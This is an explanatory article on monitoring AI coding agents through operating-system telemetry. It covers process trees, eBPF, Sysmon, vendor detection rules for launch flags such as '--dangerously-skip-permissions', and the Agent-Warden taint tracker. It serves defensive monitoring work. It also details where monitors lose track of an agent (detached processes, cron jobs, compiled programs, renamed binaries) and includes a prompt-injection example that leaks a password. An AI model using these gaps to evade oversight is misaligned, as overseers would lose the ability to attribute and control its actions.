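# Monitoring AI agent processes on a workstation

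## How a coding agent runs on a workstation and what a monitor can record

A coding agent is a program that sends a programming task to a large language model and carries out the file edits, commands and other steps the model specifies. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor from Anysphere all work this way. The model normally runs on the provider's servers, while the agent runs on the developer's workstation under the developer's account. The operating system treats the agent like any other program.

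Monitoring agent processes means observing the agent program, and everything it starts, through the operating system. Companies already run software on workstations that records which programs start, which files they open and which network addresses they contact. Security staff call these records telemetry. Telemetry is easiest to interpret for software whose code limits what it will do, which makes a coding agent difficult to monitor, since its behaviour depends on the text its model is given. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026), by two researchers at the security company Sysdig, likens agents to human users rather than to conventional programs, because nobody can tell from the program file alone what an agent will read or run.

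### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, structured requests that each name a tool (read a file, run a command) and give its arguments. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation, the model's reply names the command, and the application runs it and returns the output.

Suppose a developer has a web shop project with a failing test, and types "fix the failing checkout test" into Claude Code.

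1. The agent program combines the message with its standing instructions, the list of available tools and the conversation so far, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model's reply arrives. It contains a tool call: read the settings file `config/test.env`. Among the settings in that file is a database password.
3. The agent program checks the call against its permission rules, opens the file and adds the contents to the conversation.
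4. The longer conversation goes back to the model. The next reply asks for the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The agent program starts a shell, the shell runs the command, and during the run a test program contacts an outside host.
5. The test output goes back to the model. More rounds follow, with an edit to the code and another test run, until a reply arrives that contains no tool call. The agent program shows that reply to the developer and waits.

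The password has already left the machine by step 4, before any test runs. Claude Code sends the files it reads to Anthropic or another configured provider, and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that isolating the agent does not change this. Because the agent works by sending file contents to the model, an operator who wants to know whether a secret "got out" has to specify which destinations count.

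Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a very similar session. Asked to fix the tests for a login module, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests, and writes a one-line answer. Codex follows the same loop, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Anthropic uses "turn" to mean one round trip between model and tools, while Bolin uses it to mean everything from the developer's message to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

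*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers at a university research group use Claude Code and Codex, provides clearer terms for an agent's work. A *session* is one continuing conversation with its accumulated context. In a session, the developer makes one or more *requests*, each a task in plain language. The agent resolves each request in *steps*. A step is one reply from the model, including its tool calls. The checkout example is one session with one request and, so far, two steps.

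TraceLab also indicates how much activity there is to monitor. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers over roughly eight months. The sessions contain 432,510 tool calls, or about 10,000 per developer. A record of this size is too large for anyone to read line by line. Half of the sessions contain 25 tool calls or fewer, but the average is 101 and the top one percent contain more than 1,400. The median call lasts 0.3 seconds. The data reflect the researchers' own working habits, and developers elsewhere may use agents more or less heavily.

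### Processes, and what happens inside them

A process is one running instance of a program. The operating system gives each process a number and remembers which process started it, and the resulting record of parents and children is the process tree. Here is the tree for the checkout example at the moment the test runs, with invented process numbers and without a further short-lived shell that `npm` starts on the way:

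```
zsh  (4100)                 the developer's terminal
└─ claude  (4210)           the agent program
   └─ bash  (4388)          shell for one tool call
      └─ npm  (4391)        runs the project's tests
         └─ node  (4402)    test program; contacts the outside host
```

A monitor that records only program starts will miss much of a coding agent's file work. In Claude Code, the tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages run inside the agent's own process, so reading a settings file, for example, doesn't start a new process for the monitor to record. Each shell command does run in a separate process, according to Anthropic's reference page for the tools.

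How much a process monitor misses depends on the product. In Bolin's worked example, Codex reads a project's README file by running `cat`, a small program that prints a file, through the shell. This creates new processes, whereas the same read in Claude Code leaves only a file access. The tool counts that Zhu and colleagues report fit this difference. Running commands, reading files and editing files make up over 80 percent of Claude Code's calls. Codex's three leading tools, which run a command, send input to a running command and apply a patch, make up 95 percent of its calls. Claude Code also varies by operating system. By default, it searches files through the shell on macOS and Linux but has dedicated search tools on Windows.

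Some of an agent's work happens in helper processes. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools or data, such as access to a database or an issue tracker, through the Model Context Protocol. A local MCP server runs as a separate process. So do the scripts that agents call through hooks, which are the points at which an agent program reports its next or latest action to outside code. One server process can answer tool calls for the whole session. If the agent had fetched the password through an MCP server, the file access would appear under the server's name, and the call would not have started a new process.

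A process makes a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, whenever it needs to do anything outside its own memory. Opening `config/test.env` takes one system call, starting `bash` takes at least two on Linux (`fork` to create a new process and `execve` to load a program into it), and contacting the outside host takes another (`connect`). In one ten-second session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured, five rounds of the agent's loop produced 64 `execve` events.

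Before the kernel grants a request, it checks the principal, the account or identity under which the process runs. Claude Code runs as the developer, so it can run any command that the developer could, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states. The terminal, the agent, the shell and the test program in the tree above all have the same principal, so a monitor can't use it to tell them apart.

### The event records

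A monitor that recorded every relevant system call in the example would produce something like this. The times and the address are invented too.

| Time | Process | Parent | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11.20 | claude (4210) | zsh (4100) | file open | `config/test.env`, for reading |
| 10:02:15.02 | bash (4388) | claude (4210) | program start | `bash -c "npm test"` |
| 10:02:15.06 | npm (4391) | bash (4388) | program start | `npm test` |
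| 10:02:15.41 | node (4402) | npm (4391) | program start | `node test/checkout.test.js` |
| 10:02:15.78 | node (4402) | npm (4391) | connection | 203.0.113.25, port 443 |
| 10:02:16.28 | node (4402) | npm (4391) | exit | |

The table has no row for the agent sending the password to the model provider. Agents keep a connection to the model open between rounds, so sending the file's contents may not create a new connection event. The table records only an address and a port for the last connection, which could have carried either the password or a harmless test order.

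Real monitors record less than this, and what they leave out differs by operating system.

On Linux, the most flexible source of event data is eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. A monitor attaches these programs to the events it needs and collects nothing else. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attaches them to program starts, file opens and connections. Its filter follows `fork` and `execve` to build the process tree and discards, inside the kernel, every event that does not come from the agent or its descendants. AgentSight also reads the traffic between the agent and its model, which ordinary eBPF monitors do not attempt. An older source is the Linux audit system, whose background program `auditd` writes kernel events to a log according to the administrator's rules. Its records include the process, its parent, the account and the identity with which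 the user first logged in, which stays the same even after a switch to the administrator account. The log contains file opens only if a rule covers them, and a rule that covers all of them produces an enormous log.

The Windows kernel and many applications publish events through Event Tracing for Windows. A monitor has to subscribe to the process, file and network events, and it can miss some if it falls behind. Many organisations use Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that turns system activity into readable log entries. For a new process, the field list in EventSentry's *Event ID 1* includes the full command line, the working directory, the user, and the parent's program and command line. The entry also has a unique identifier for the process, which is useful because Windows reuses process numbers. Sysmon can link each network connection to the process that made it, but Microsoft's *Understanding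 Sysmon events* notes that this event is off by default because of its volume. A separate event for name lookups supplies the host name when a connection shows only an address. Sysmon logs when files are created or overwritten but has no event for an ordinary read, so it would not record a process opening `config/test.env` to read it.

On macOS, monitors use Apple's Endpoint Security framework. A program with Apple's permission can subscribe to events such as program starts, exits and file opens, and can block some of them before they happen. Each event includes the code signature of the process responsible, which helps distinguish a genuine copy of an agent from another program with the same name. A separate Apple framework, Network Extension, handles internet traffic, so a monitor needs both to cover the whole example.

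Polling is the simplest method and works on all three systems. The monitor reads the list of running processes every few seconds and notes what has changed. This needs no special access to the kernel, but it can miss short-lived programs. A monitor that checks every *T* seconds detects a program that runs for *d* seconds with probability *d*/*T* when *d* is shorter than *T*. The test program in the example runs for 0.87 seconds, so a monitor that checks every five seconds finds it about 17 percent of the time. For a program that lasts 0.3 seconds, the median duration of a tool call in TraceLab, the chance is 6 percent. Polling can therefore show that Claude Code is open on a machine, but it is close to useless for establishing what Claude Code did there.

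| Source | Agent opens the settings file | Shell and test programs start | Test program connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF monitor | if attached to file opens | if attached to program starts | if attached to connections |
| `auditd` | if a rule covers it | if a rule covers it | if a rule covers it |
| Event Tracing for Windows | with the file channel | with the process channel | with the network channel |
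| Sysmon | no | yes | only once enabled |
| Endpoint Security | yes | yes | no |
| Polling the process list | no | only if running at that moment | no |

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software collects events from sources like these on many workstations, compares them with rules for suspicious behaviour, and raises an alert or blocks the action. An EDR product may collect more than the table shows, since vendors add their own sensors, but it cannot apply a rule to an event that its sensors did not record.

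### Four questions to put to the record

An operator investigating an alert about the connection to 203.0.113.25 needs to know which agent was running, whether the agent made the connection rather than the developer or another program, which session or request it came from, and why it happened.

The agent is easy to identify in the example because a process called `claude` appears in the tree. An agent is harder to identify when it runs on a general-purpose interpreter and appears under the interpreter's name, as many unrelated programs do.

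A monitor can tell the agent's processes from the developer's mostly by their ancestry. Both run under the same account, and if the developer typed `npm test` into a second terminal, the command and the connection would look the same too. Only the chain of parent processes would differ, because it would lead back to a terminal without passing through `claude`. Timing is a weak substitute because the developer may well be running commands elsewhere while the agent waits. Zhu and colleagues found that sessions stay open for 8.2 hours on average and that 92 percent of this time is spent waiting for the human. The chain breaks if `bash` exits while a program it started is still running. Linux then gives that program a new parent, and a monitor that did not record the original start can no longer connect it to the agent.

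An unbroken chain of parent processes proves that the agent program started the shell in which the test ran, but the code that made the connection may be something the developer wrote a year ago. The developer also may not have seen the command before it ran, because terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a classifier, rather than the user, reviews most actions.

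A session is even harder to identify, because sessions and processes do not match one to one. A developer who closes Claude Code and resumes the conversation the next day continues the same session in a new process. A single process can also handle several requests in turn, and the kernel's events do not mark where each one ends. A background command started from the main conversation can keep running after the final answer, so a connection at 10:30 may belong to a request that the developer thought was finished at 10:05.

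For this the operator needs the agent's own records. Claude Code and Codex both log every session by default. According to Zhu and colleagues, these logs contain the user's messages, each tool call with its arguments, the results and a timestamp for every event. In the example, the log would show the request to fix the test, then a call to read the file and another to run `npm test`. Zhu and colleagues don't list process numbers among the contents, so an operator has to match log entries to system events by time and command text. The log also records only the tool call and its result, so it would include the test's printed output but not the test program's connection, unless the program printed something about it. Claude Code's log is a plain text file in the developer's home directory, so any program running under the same account can normally change it.

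The reason for the action is the hardest of the four to recover. System events do not contain it, as Zheng and colleagues stress, because at that level an agent writing an ordinary script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. The session log provides more evidence, but both products encrypt the model's reasoning, so the operator can read only what the user asked for and what the model then requested.

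That gap matters most in prompt injection, where the model follows text in the material the agent reads as if it were an instruction from the user. Current models are vulnerable to this because they receive the user's wishes and the contents of files through the same channel. A comment in the checkout test might contain an instruction to change the test so that it sends the database password to an outside server. The injection takes place while the model processes the text, which can't be observed from the kernel. The monitor records an edit to a test file, a run of `npm test` and a connection from `node`, and it would record the same events if the developer had asked for a test that contacts a payment provider.

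## Recognising which agents are running: Sysdig's study of three command-line agents

Some agents are harder to identify in a process tree than `claude` was in the checkout example. For their March 2026 study, Hernández and Lo Prete ran Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and recorded the agents' system calls with Sysdig's software and with Falco, an open-source tool that checks system events against written rules. All three agents work in a terminal and follow the same loop, but they look quite different in a process list.

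### Why the process name is not enough

Claude Code was a single program file built with Bun, a JavaScript runtime, and its path depended on the installation. Gemini CLI was a script run by Node, a JavaScript interpreter many developers already have, so its process showed Node's program file. Codex CLI was a standalone program compiled from Rust, with its own path. Hernández and Lo Prete concluded that no single test would recognise all three and mapped each installation separately.

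Gemini CLI causes the most trouble for a monitor that goes by name. These invented records show why:

```
name     program file                                   command line
claude   /home/dev/.local/share/claude/versions/2.1.90  claude
codex    /home/dev/bin/codex                            codex
node     /usr/bin/node                                  node /usr/local/bin/gemini
node     /usr/bin/node                                  node server.js
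```

The last two processes have the same name and program file, and only the command line distinguishes the agent from the developer's web server.

Sysdig delivers its rules to paying customers, so outsiders can't easily check the patterns it uses. Its competitor Elastic publishes comparable rules. One of them, *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, identifies an agent by any one of several features, which the table lists beside Sysdig's findings.

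| Agent | Program file in Sysdig's study | Names in Elastic's rule | Other features in Elastic's rule | Configuration folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Bun program, own path | `claude` | a known installation folder, or Node with `@anthropic-ai/claude-code` in its arguments | `~/.claude/` |
| Gemini CLI | shared Node interpreter | `gemini`, `gemini-cli` | Node with `@google/gemini-cli` or a script named `gemini` in its arguments | `~/.gemini/` |
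| Codex CLI | Rust program, own path | `codex` and variants such as `codex-linux-x64` | Node with `@openai/codex` or a script named `codex` in its arguments | `~/.codex/` |

Elastic takes less care in its *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* rule, which relies largely on a list of process names. A copy of Gemini CLI that runs as `node` matches none of those names.

A monitor can identify the agent program itself by its path and command line. To identify the programs the agent starts, it has to trace their ancestry beyond the immediate parent. In the checkout example, checking only the immediate parent would find `bash`, whose parent is `claude`, but miss the test program, whose parent is `npm`. The field list in Sysdig's later *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* describes a better method. The monitor recognises the agent when it starts, marks that process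 as the session root, and labels every process below it. These labels depend on the process tree, which can break.

The configuration folder is weak evidence by itself, since any program running under the developer's account can open it. A process at an unfamiliar path that keeps its settings in `~/.codex/` is probably Codex, but a program copying the access tokens stored there would open the same folder. Access to the folder is most useful for confirming a tentative identification based on the path or command line.

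### Ten seconds of one session

In the ten-second session with 64 program starts, Hernández and Lo Prete saw a new `bash` shell start in each of the five rounds, run a single command and exit before the agent contacted the model again. They also recorded several outbound HTTPS connections and a process tree several levels deep, though the developer saw only one reply.

The session averaged about 13 program starts per round. A shell and a command that started nothing else would account for only two of them, so most of the 64 were probably programs further down the process tree. Hernández and Lo Prete don't break the number down. They also don't report how many sessions they captured or how the three agents compared, so we can't assume 64 is typical.

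A monitor might in principle identify an agent that no one has mapped yet by the pattern of its loop (a lasting connection to a model provider, with short-lived shells at intervals). Sysdig has not built a rule on this pattern. Hernández and Lo Prete consider profiles of normal agent behaviour promising but still an open problem.

### Four rules for known agents

With identification in place, the study's four rules are simple, and they apply to all three agents.

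The installation rule fires when a package manager, a download tool or an installer script starts a process that matches an agent's installation signature. A company that permits agents can use the alerts to list who has them, and a company that doesn't can treat every alert as an unauthorised installation. The rule works only if a monitor is running on the machine during the installation, so it will miss agents installed before monitoring began.

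The rule on outside access fires when a process outside the agent's own family reads or writes the agent's configuration folder. That folder holds access tokens, session data and settings, and a stolen token lets a thief use the developer's model account. The rule depends heavily on identifying the agent correctly. If an update moves Claude Code to a path that the monitor doesn't recognise, the agent's own routine reads of `~/.claude/` trigger the rule. A developer who opens the settings in a text editor also triggers it unless someone has written an exception. Elastic's narrower rule, *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File*, covers only changes to the files and alerts only if the process has not made such changes within a set period. Elastic warns that a legitimate program making its first change will still trigger it.

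A third rule covers an agent's reads of sensitive files, such as stored credentials. A read by Claude Code's own process already identifies the agent, but when Codex reads a file through `cat`, the monitor has to recognise `cat` as a descendant of Codex. The read of `config/test.env` in the checkout example would raise an alert if that file is on the rule's list of sensitive files, which Hernández and Lo Prete don't publish.

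The last rule checks the flags (command-line options) a user sets when launching an agent. Each agent has flags that switch off permission prompts or other safety controls: `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` in Codex, and `--yolo` in Gemini CLI. Because the flag is in the launch command, the rule raises an alert before the agent has done anything. Other vendors also check for such flags. Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated* finds them in Linux audit records, so the method works without an eBPF monitor.

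A flag is good evidence of how someone started the agent, but its absence is much weaker evidence of how the agent ran, since a settings file can loosen the same controls. Sysdig has since added a field for the approval mode in force. For Codex, it merges the command line, the profile and the configuration file to get the value. For Claude Code, the value comes from a hook or the session's transcript. A flag also doesn't prove that anything went wrong, and Elastic names approved sandboxes and internal automation as ordinary reasons for using one. Hernández and Lo Prete are still investigating how agents get around their controls without any flag.

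Sysdig sells the product that these rules belong to. The study documents the three program types, the folder locations and the captured session. It calls its indicators high-confidence and says that the rules were tuned on production workloads, but it gives no count of correct alerts, missed cases or false alarms. The company's marketing goes further. Carter (2026), in *Runtime security for AI coding agents*, claims that the rules distinguish normal use from "risky or clearly malicious behavior", and Sysdig's press release lists fewer false positives among the aims. On the same day as Carter's post, Hernández and Lo Prete wrote that they do not try to interpret what an agent intends. Their description is more accurate, because a rule that detects reads of a credential file fires whether the read is malicious or the developer asked for it.

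### Microsoft Defender's inventory

An inventory lists the agents present on a company's machines, and it can include agents that were there before monitoring began. On 1 May, Microsoft (2026) announced an inventory for Defender, its EDR product. Defender and Intune, Microsoft's device management service, would discover agents on Windows machines, starting with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI were to follow. On 2 June, Microsoft's Eitan Shteinberg announced coverage of more than 20 types of agent in *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026). The inventory still doesn't show agents that Microsoft hasn't added, so a company that found no Claude Code in it in early May could not conclude that Claude Code was absent from its machines.

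Microsoft's documentation lists 23 supported agents, counting some products more than once. Codex, for example, appears as a command-line program, a desktop app and an editor extension. Shteinberg lists Windows and macOS as supported, but the documentation mentions only Windows. Before trusting an empty list, an operator with Macs can check coverage by installing a known agent on one of them and seeing whether it appears.

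Each entry stands for one combination of user, device and agent type. If the same user runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory shows a single agent. According to Microsoft, an entry includes:

- the agent's name, version and related process
- the device and user
- the dates when Defender first saw the agent and last updated the entry
- the integrity level (the trust level that Windows assigns to the process), a trust indicator and the auto-approve status
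- any MCP servers that Defender detected in its configuration

From this information, an operator can learn that Claude Code is on the laptop with auto-approve switched on, but not what it has done, such as reading `config/test.env` or running `npm test`. Defender also maps what each agent could reach. In Shteinberg's example, ChatGPT Desktop is linked to an Amazon cloud account and, through it, to stored files, an encryption key and servers. The app has no cloud permissions of its own and inherits those of the account. The map would look the same if the app had never accessed any of these resources. Similarly, one of Microsoft's sample queries matches agents to every user with credentials on the device, so on a shared machine the results can include people who have never started the agent.

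Defender's discovery feature does not raise alerts itself. A customer can search its results together with Defender's process, file and network telemetry, or write a custom alert, but in either case the evidence of what an agent did comes from that telemetry. Microsoft sells behavioural protection as a separate feature. It works through agent hooks, and Microsoft's *AI agent runtime protection overview* lists only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI as supported. Miller's *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (2026), written for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, calls the protected range narrow but important and says that both features are in preview and will require the Plan 2 licence.

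Neither the announcement nor the discovery documentation explains how Defender recognises an agent or how many it misses. The figure of "more than 20" counts the agents on a list and is not a detection rate. Other inventories have the same scope. According to The Hacker News' promotional *Product Walkthrough* (2026), Bitdefender's recognises more than 50 agents on Windows and records which AI software is present and how it is configured, but not how people use it.

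### Cases where the usual features fail

Several editor extensions can run in the same process. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's editor, runs its extensions in a helper process called the extension host. An older edition of the documentation, Microsoft's *Extending Visual Studio Code*, says that all activated extensions share one host process. The current page, Microsoft's *Extension Host*, describes up to three kinds of host (local, web and remote), depending on how the developer uses the editor. The host has the same permissions as the editor, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*. Suppose a developer has two coding agents and a spelling checker installed as extensions, and something inside the host opens `config/test.env`. The event contains the host's process number, program file and account, which are the same for all three extensions.

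Shell commands are a little easier, because they create a child process. An Elastic rule assigns child processes to agents by the parent's name, and its list includes `Cursor Helper (Plugin)`, a helper process of the Cursor editor. If an ordinary extension in that helper starts a program, the rule gives that program the same label because it has the same parent.

Newer versions of VS Code run many agent sessions in a separate process. Microsoft's *Agent Host architecture* describes a host that contains adapters for Copilot, Claude and Codex, while ordinary extensions stay in the extension host. Agents in the new host no longer share a process with extensions such as a spelling checker, but the three agents can share one with each other. An adapter may start its agent as a separate program, which would make the agent's own path visible again, but the documentation doesn't specify this for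 each agent. Sessions that use the older "Local" option still run in the extension host, so a monitor has to handle both arrangements until Microsoft removes that option in February 2027. The Agent Host can also run in a container or on a remote machine, in which case the agent's commands run there and a monitor on the laptop may detect only the connection.

Rules that match a program's name fail if the program is renamed, and path patterns also fail if it is moved to another folder. Hernández and Lo Prete report no test with a renamed agent. Product names also change, so a rule in Elastic's *Update v8.19.15* has to list OpenClaw, Moltbot and Clawdbot, all of which run under Node. Routine updates are a more common problem. Elastic's pattern for Claude Code ends in a wildcard after the `versions` folder, so it still matches after an update, whereas a list of file fingerprints would need a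 new entry for every release. A code signature survives both renaming and updates, but for an agent that runs as a script it identifies only the interpreter. Sysdig's descriptions of the three agents date from March 2026, and an operator should check them again whenever a vendor changes how it packages its agent.

Two sessions of the same agent have the same program file, account and configuration folder, and often the same command line. If the developer opens them in separate terminals, each has its own session root, so a monitor can keep their descendants apart, though Defender's inventory still shows one entry for both. Inside an Agent Host, two sessions can share a process, so the monitor can't separate them by root and needs an identifier from the agent. Sysdig takes this identifier from a hook event if there is one, and otherwise from a resume option on the command line, the agent's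 record for each process, or the transcript's filename. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) presents a newer tool from the Falco team that applies rules to the agent's tool calls instead of its system calls. All of these methods depend on the agent program to report its session correctly.

One agent can also start another. If Claude Code runs Codex through the shell, the tree might look like this:

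```
claude  (5210)
└─ bash  (5302)
   └─ codex  (5303)
      └─ bash  (5317)
         └─ cat  (5318)     reads config/test.env
```

Claude Code ran Codex, which ran `cat`. An operator looking for the log that contains the tool call needs the nearest recognised ancestor, Codex, while one who wants to know where the task came from has to look further up the process tree. Sysdig's fields give one agent name and one session root per event, and the published definitions don't specify which agent is reported when one has launched another. A monitor should record both agents. Launch flags can also come from a parent agent, so if process 5303 has a flag that disables approvals, the developer may never have typed it.

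VS Code can nest agents without creating such a tree. According to Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes*, a preview feature lets one session contain another that uses a different agent, so Claude can, for example, review a plan Copilot wrote. Both may run in the Agent Host, in which case the handover need not start a new program.

None of the features discussed so far distinguishes a personal login from a company one. A developer can sign in to Claude Code with either, and the program file, command line, process tree and operating-system account stay the same. With a personal login, the company's source code reaches the model provider under an account that the company doesn't control. A Defender entry identifies the person on the device, but Microsoft's list of fields doesn't include the account at the model provider. Sysdig's newer field list includes the signed-in account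 and its organisation. Without such a field, an operator can establish that the developer's copy of Claude Code read the password file, but not whose Anthropic account received it.

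## Tracing an action to an agent after the process tree breaks: Agent-Warden

A monitor that has recognised Claude Code uses process ancestry to attribute other programs to it, but an agent can also cause a program to run without being its ancestor. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research monitor for Linux that looks for such programs by tracking files as well as processes.

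### Where ancestry stops identifying the agent

When an agent's shell exits before a program it started, such as a test server, the program's new parent is often `systemd`, which starts and supervises background services on Linux. Malicious code can cause this deliberately. Cui and colleagues describe a compromised agent that starts an intermediate process, which launches a detached child and immediately exits. A monitor that recorded the start of both the intermediate process and the child can still trace the child to the agent.

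Operating systems reuse process numbers, which can also lead a monitor to mislabel programs. Suppose a monitor's table lists `bash` (4388) under Claude Code. If the monitor doesn't delete the entry when `bash` exits, the next program to get the number 4388, such as the developer's music player, inherits the label. On Windows, a child's record keeps its parent's number after the parent exits, so an unrelated program that later gets that number looks like the parent. Storing each process's start time with its number prevents both mistakes.

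Better recording doesn't help when the agent was never an ancestor at all. Suppose `cron`, the standard Linux scheduler, runs the developer's script `scripts/report.sh` every hour. At 10:05 Claude Code edits the script, and at 11:00 the process tree looks like this:

```
cron  (812)
└─ sh  (6120)          runs scripts/report.sh
   └─ curl  (6124)     contacts 203.0.113.25
```

The process tree is complete and correct, but it doesn't include Claude Code. If the developer had run the script by hand, the tree would lead back to `zsh`, as it would for a script the developer wrote alone.

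Background services that start programs on request have a similar effect. When an agent runs `docker run`, the `docker` command passes the request to Docker's background service, which starts the program. In the process tree, the command appears below the agent, but the program appears below the service.

### How Agent-Warden passes on a mark

The operator first designates one or more agent processes, and Agent-Warden marks them. (It doesn't recognise agents by itself, so it depends on the paths and command lines that other monitors use.) Its eBPF programs then pass the mark on according to four rules:

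- A new process inherits its parent's mark and keeps it after loading a different program.
- When a marked process writes to a regular file, the file becomes marked.
- When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process becomes marked.
- When a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

Agent-Warden waits for the result of each read or write, so it ignores attempts that fail or transfer no data. The mark belongs to the file's inode, the kernel's record of the file, which is separate from the file's name, so renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.

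Cui and colleagues also write the rules as an equation. Let *τ* be a row of ones and zeros with one entry for every process and file, where 1 means marked. Each event has a source and a target. A write goes from the process to the file, a read from the file to the process, and an exit from the child to the parent. The matrix *C* for an event contains a single 1, in the source's row and the target's column. The marks after the event are

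*τ*(*t*+1) = *τ*(*t*) ∨ (*τ*(*t*) ⊗ *C*(*t*))

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition, and ∨ is "or" applied entry by entry. The update marks the target if the source is marked and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, the entries for `claude`, `report.sh` and `sh` start as (1, 0, 0). They become (1, 1, 0) after `claude` writes the script and (1, 1, 1) after `sh` reads it.

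"Or" never turns a 1 into a 0, so no event in the model removes a mark. If the developer deletes every line the agent wrote and saves the result to the same file, the file stays marked.

A 1 also doesn't show which agent it came from. To identify the agent, the operator needs Agent-Warden's other output, a record of each event's source and target. A program outside the kernel assembles these records into a graph, which the operator can follow back from a process to the agent.

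Agent-Warden has two ways of storing marks. Warden-Hash keeps them in a table indexed by process number. It suits older kernels, but the monitor has to delete old entries itself, or a new process that reuses a number may inherit the old mark. Warden-Local attaches the mark to the kernel's own record of the process, which the kernel discards when the process ends, so a new process with the same number starts without the old mark.

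### A script that runs an hour later

The table below shows the hourly report example under the four rules. It leaves out a short-lived process that `cron` creates for each job.

| Time | Event | Effect on marks | Marked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | the operator's monitor designates `claude` (4210) | `claude` becomes marked | `claude` |
| 10:05 | `claude` writes `report.sh` | the file becomes marked | `claude`, `report.sh` |
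| 10:06 | the developer closes Claude Code | its parent, `zsh`, becomes marked | `report.sh`, `zsh` |
| 11:00 | `cron` starts `sh` | none, because `cron` is unmarked | `report.sh`, `zsh` |
| 11:00 | `sh` reads `report.sh` | `sh` becomes marked | `report.sh`, `zsh`, `sh` |
| 11:00 | `sh` starts `curl`, which contacts the outside host | `curl` inherits the mark | `report.sh`, `zsh`, `sh`, `curl` |
| 11:01 | `curl` and then `sh` exit | `cron` becomes marked | `report.sh`, `zsh`, `cron` |

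An operator investigating the connection can look up `curl` in the graph and work backwards. The shell started `curl` after reading `report.sh`, which `claude` had written at 10:05. Agent-Warden doesn't record network connections, so another monitor has to raise the alert, and the operator has to match that monitor's record to Agent-Warden's by process number and time.

For a chain this short, an ordinary log of file writes would be enough. The operator could read the script's name from the command line and search the log for the last process that wrote to the script. Marks are more useful when the chain passes through several files, or when a rule has to be applied to the connection as it happens, before anyone could search a log.

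The example works because `report.sh` is a shell script, which the shell reads like any other file. Linux loads a compiled program by mapping the file into memory, and Agent-Warden doesn't observe memory-mapped access. The four rules also don't mark a process for executing a marked file. If Claude Code had compiled a small program and `cron` had run it, the connection would probably have come from an unmarked process.

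The mark on `report.sh` also has to last the hour. Agent-Warden keeps it with the in-memory copy of the inode, which the kernel may discard when memory runs short. A restart removes it too, so a developer who shuts down a laptop in the evening loses the marks on everything the agent wrote that day. Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks in the file system or in a separate database, which would add some overhead, but they haven't built this.

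### How marks spread to the developer's own work

Suppose the developer opens `report.sh` in an editor at 10:10 to check what Claude Code changed. The editor has read a marked file, so it becomes marked, and so does every file it writes from then on. Over the next hour, the developer uses the editor to write a letter to a client and to change `~/.zshrc`, the file with the terminal's start-up settings. Both files are now marked, although neither has anything to do with the agent.

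The start-up file causes the most false marks. Each new `zsh` reads it and becomes marked, and every command typed into that terminal inherits the mark. By noon the marks no longer serve their purpose of distinguishing the agent's commands from the developer's.

Background programs can spread marks just as widely. If Claude Code schedules a job, the file that lists the jobs becomes marked. `cron` becomes marked when it reads the file, and it passes the mark to every job it starts, including those the developer had already set up.

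A process also passes its mark to its parent when it exits, which is how `zsh` and `cron` came to be marked in the table. Cui and colleagues describe no exception for the agent's own process or for schedulers. Taken literally, their equation marks the terminal when the developer closes Claude Code, and any command run there afterwards inherits the mark. They acknowledge that the exit rule produces false positives when a parent never uses its child's output. They also note that an orphaned process may pass its mark to `systemd` instead of the process that started it. Since `systemd` starts most background services, this could mark a large share of the machine's processes.

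The exit rule is still useful because Agent-Warden doesn't observe pipes, which are direct connections between two running programs. A script often reads a file by running `cat` and collecting the output through a pipe. Without the exit rule, Agent-Warden would mark `cat` but not the script that received the text.

Researchers who reconstruct attacks from system records call this spread *dependency explosion*. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed architecture for investigating multi-agent systems, cites execution partitioning as the earlier remedy. Execution partitioning divides a long-running process into units of work and connects only the inputs and outputs of the same unit. An editor would then have one unit for reviewing `report.sh` and another for the letter. Agent-Warden has one mark for the whole process, so it can't make this distinction.

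Sardianos and colleagues also point out that agents influence one another through natural language, which leaves no link for the kernel to record. The same applies between an agent and a person. If Claude Code prints a command and the developer types it into an unmarked terminal, no file connects the terminal to Claude Code, so the command stays unmarked.

Neither a mark nor its absence is enough to decide who did something. A mark means only that some path leads from the agent to the process, so the operator has to look at the path. A path from `claude` to `report.sh` to the shell that executed the script is strong evidence, but one that passes through the developer's editor is very weak evidence until something else supports it.

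### What the tests measured

Cui and colleagues tested whether Agent-Warden could track a file's use outside the agent's process tree. They gave an agent a prepared task in which a script wrote a temporary configuration file and then renamed it. A separate monitoring script, which the agent hadn't started, ran `cat` on the renamed file and later wrote to a log. They compared Agent-Warden with Langfuse, a platform that collects the traces an agent application sends it.

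Langfuse recorded what happened inside the agent application but did not link it to the monitoring script. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain. The researchers ran the task 30 times on each of two machines with each of the two ways of storing marks. They inspected the graphs by hand and found every expected link in all 120 runs.

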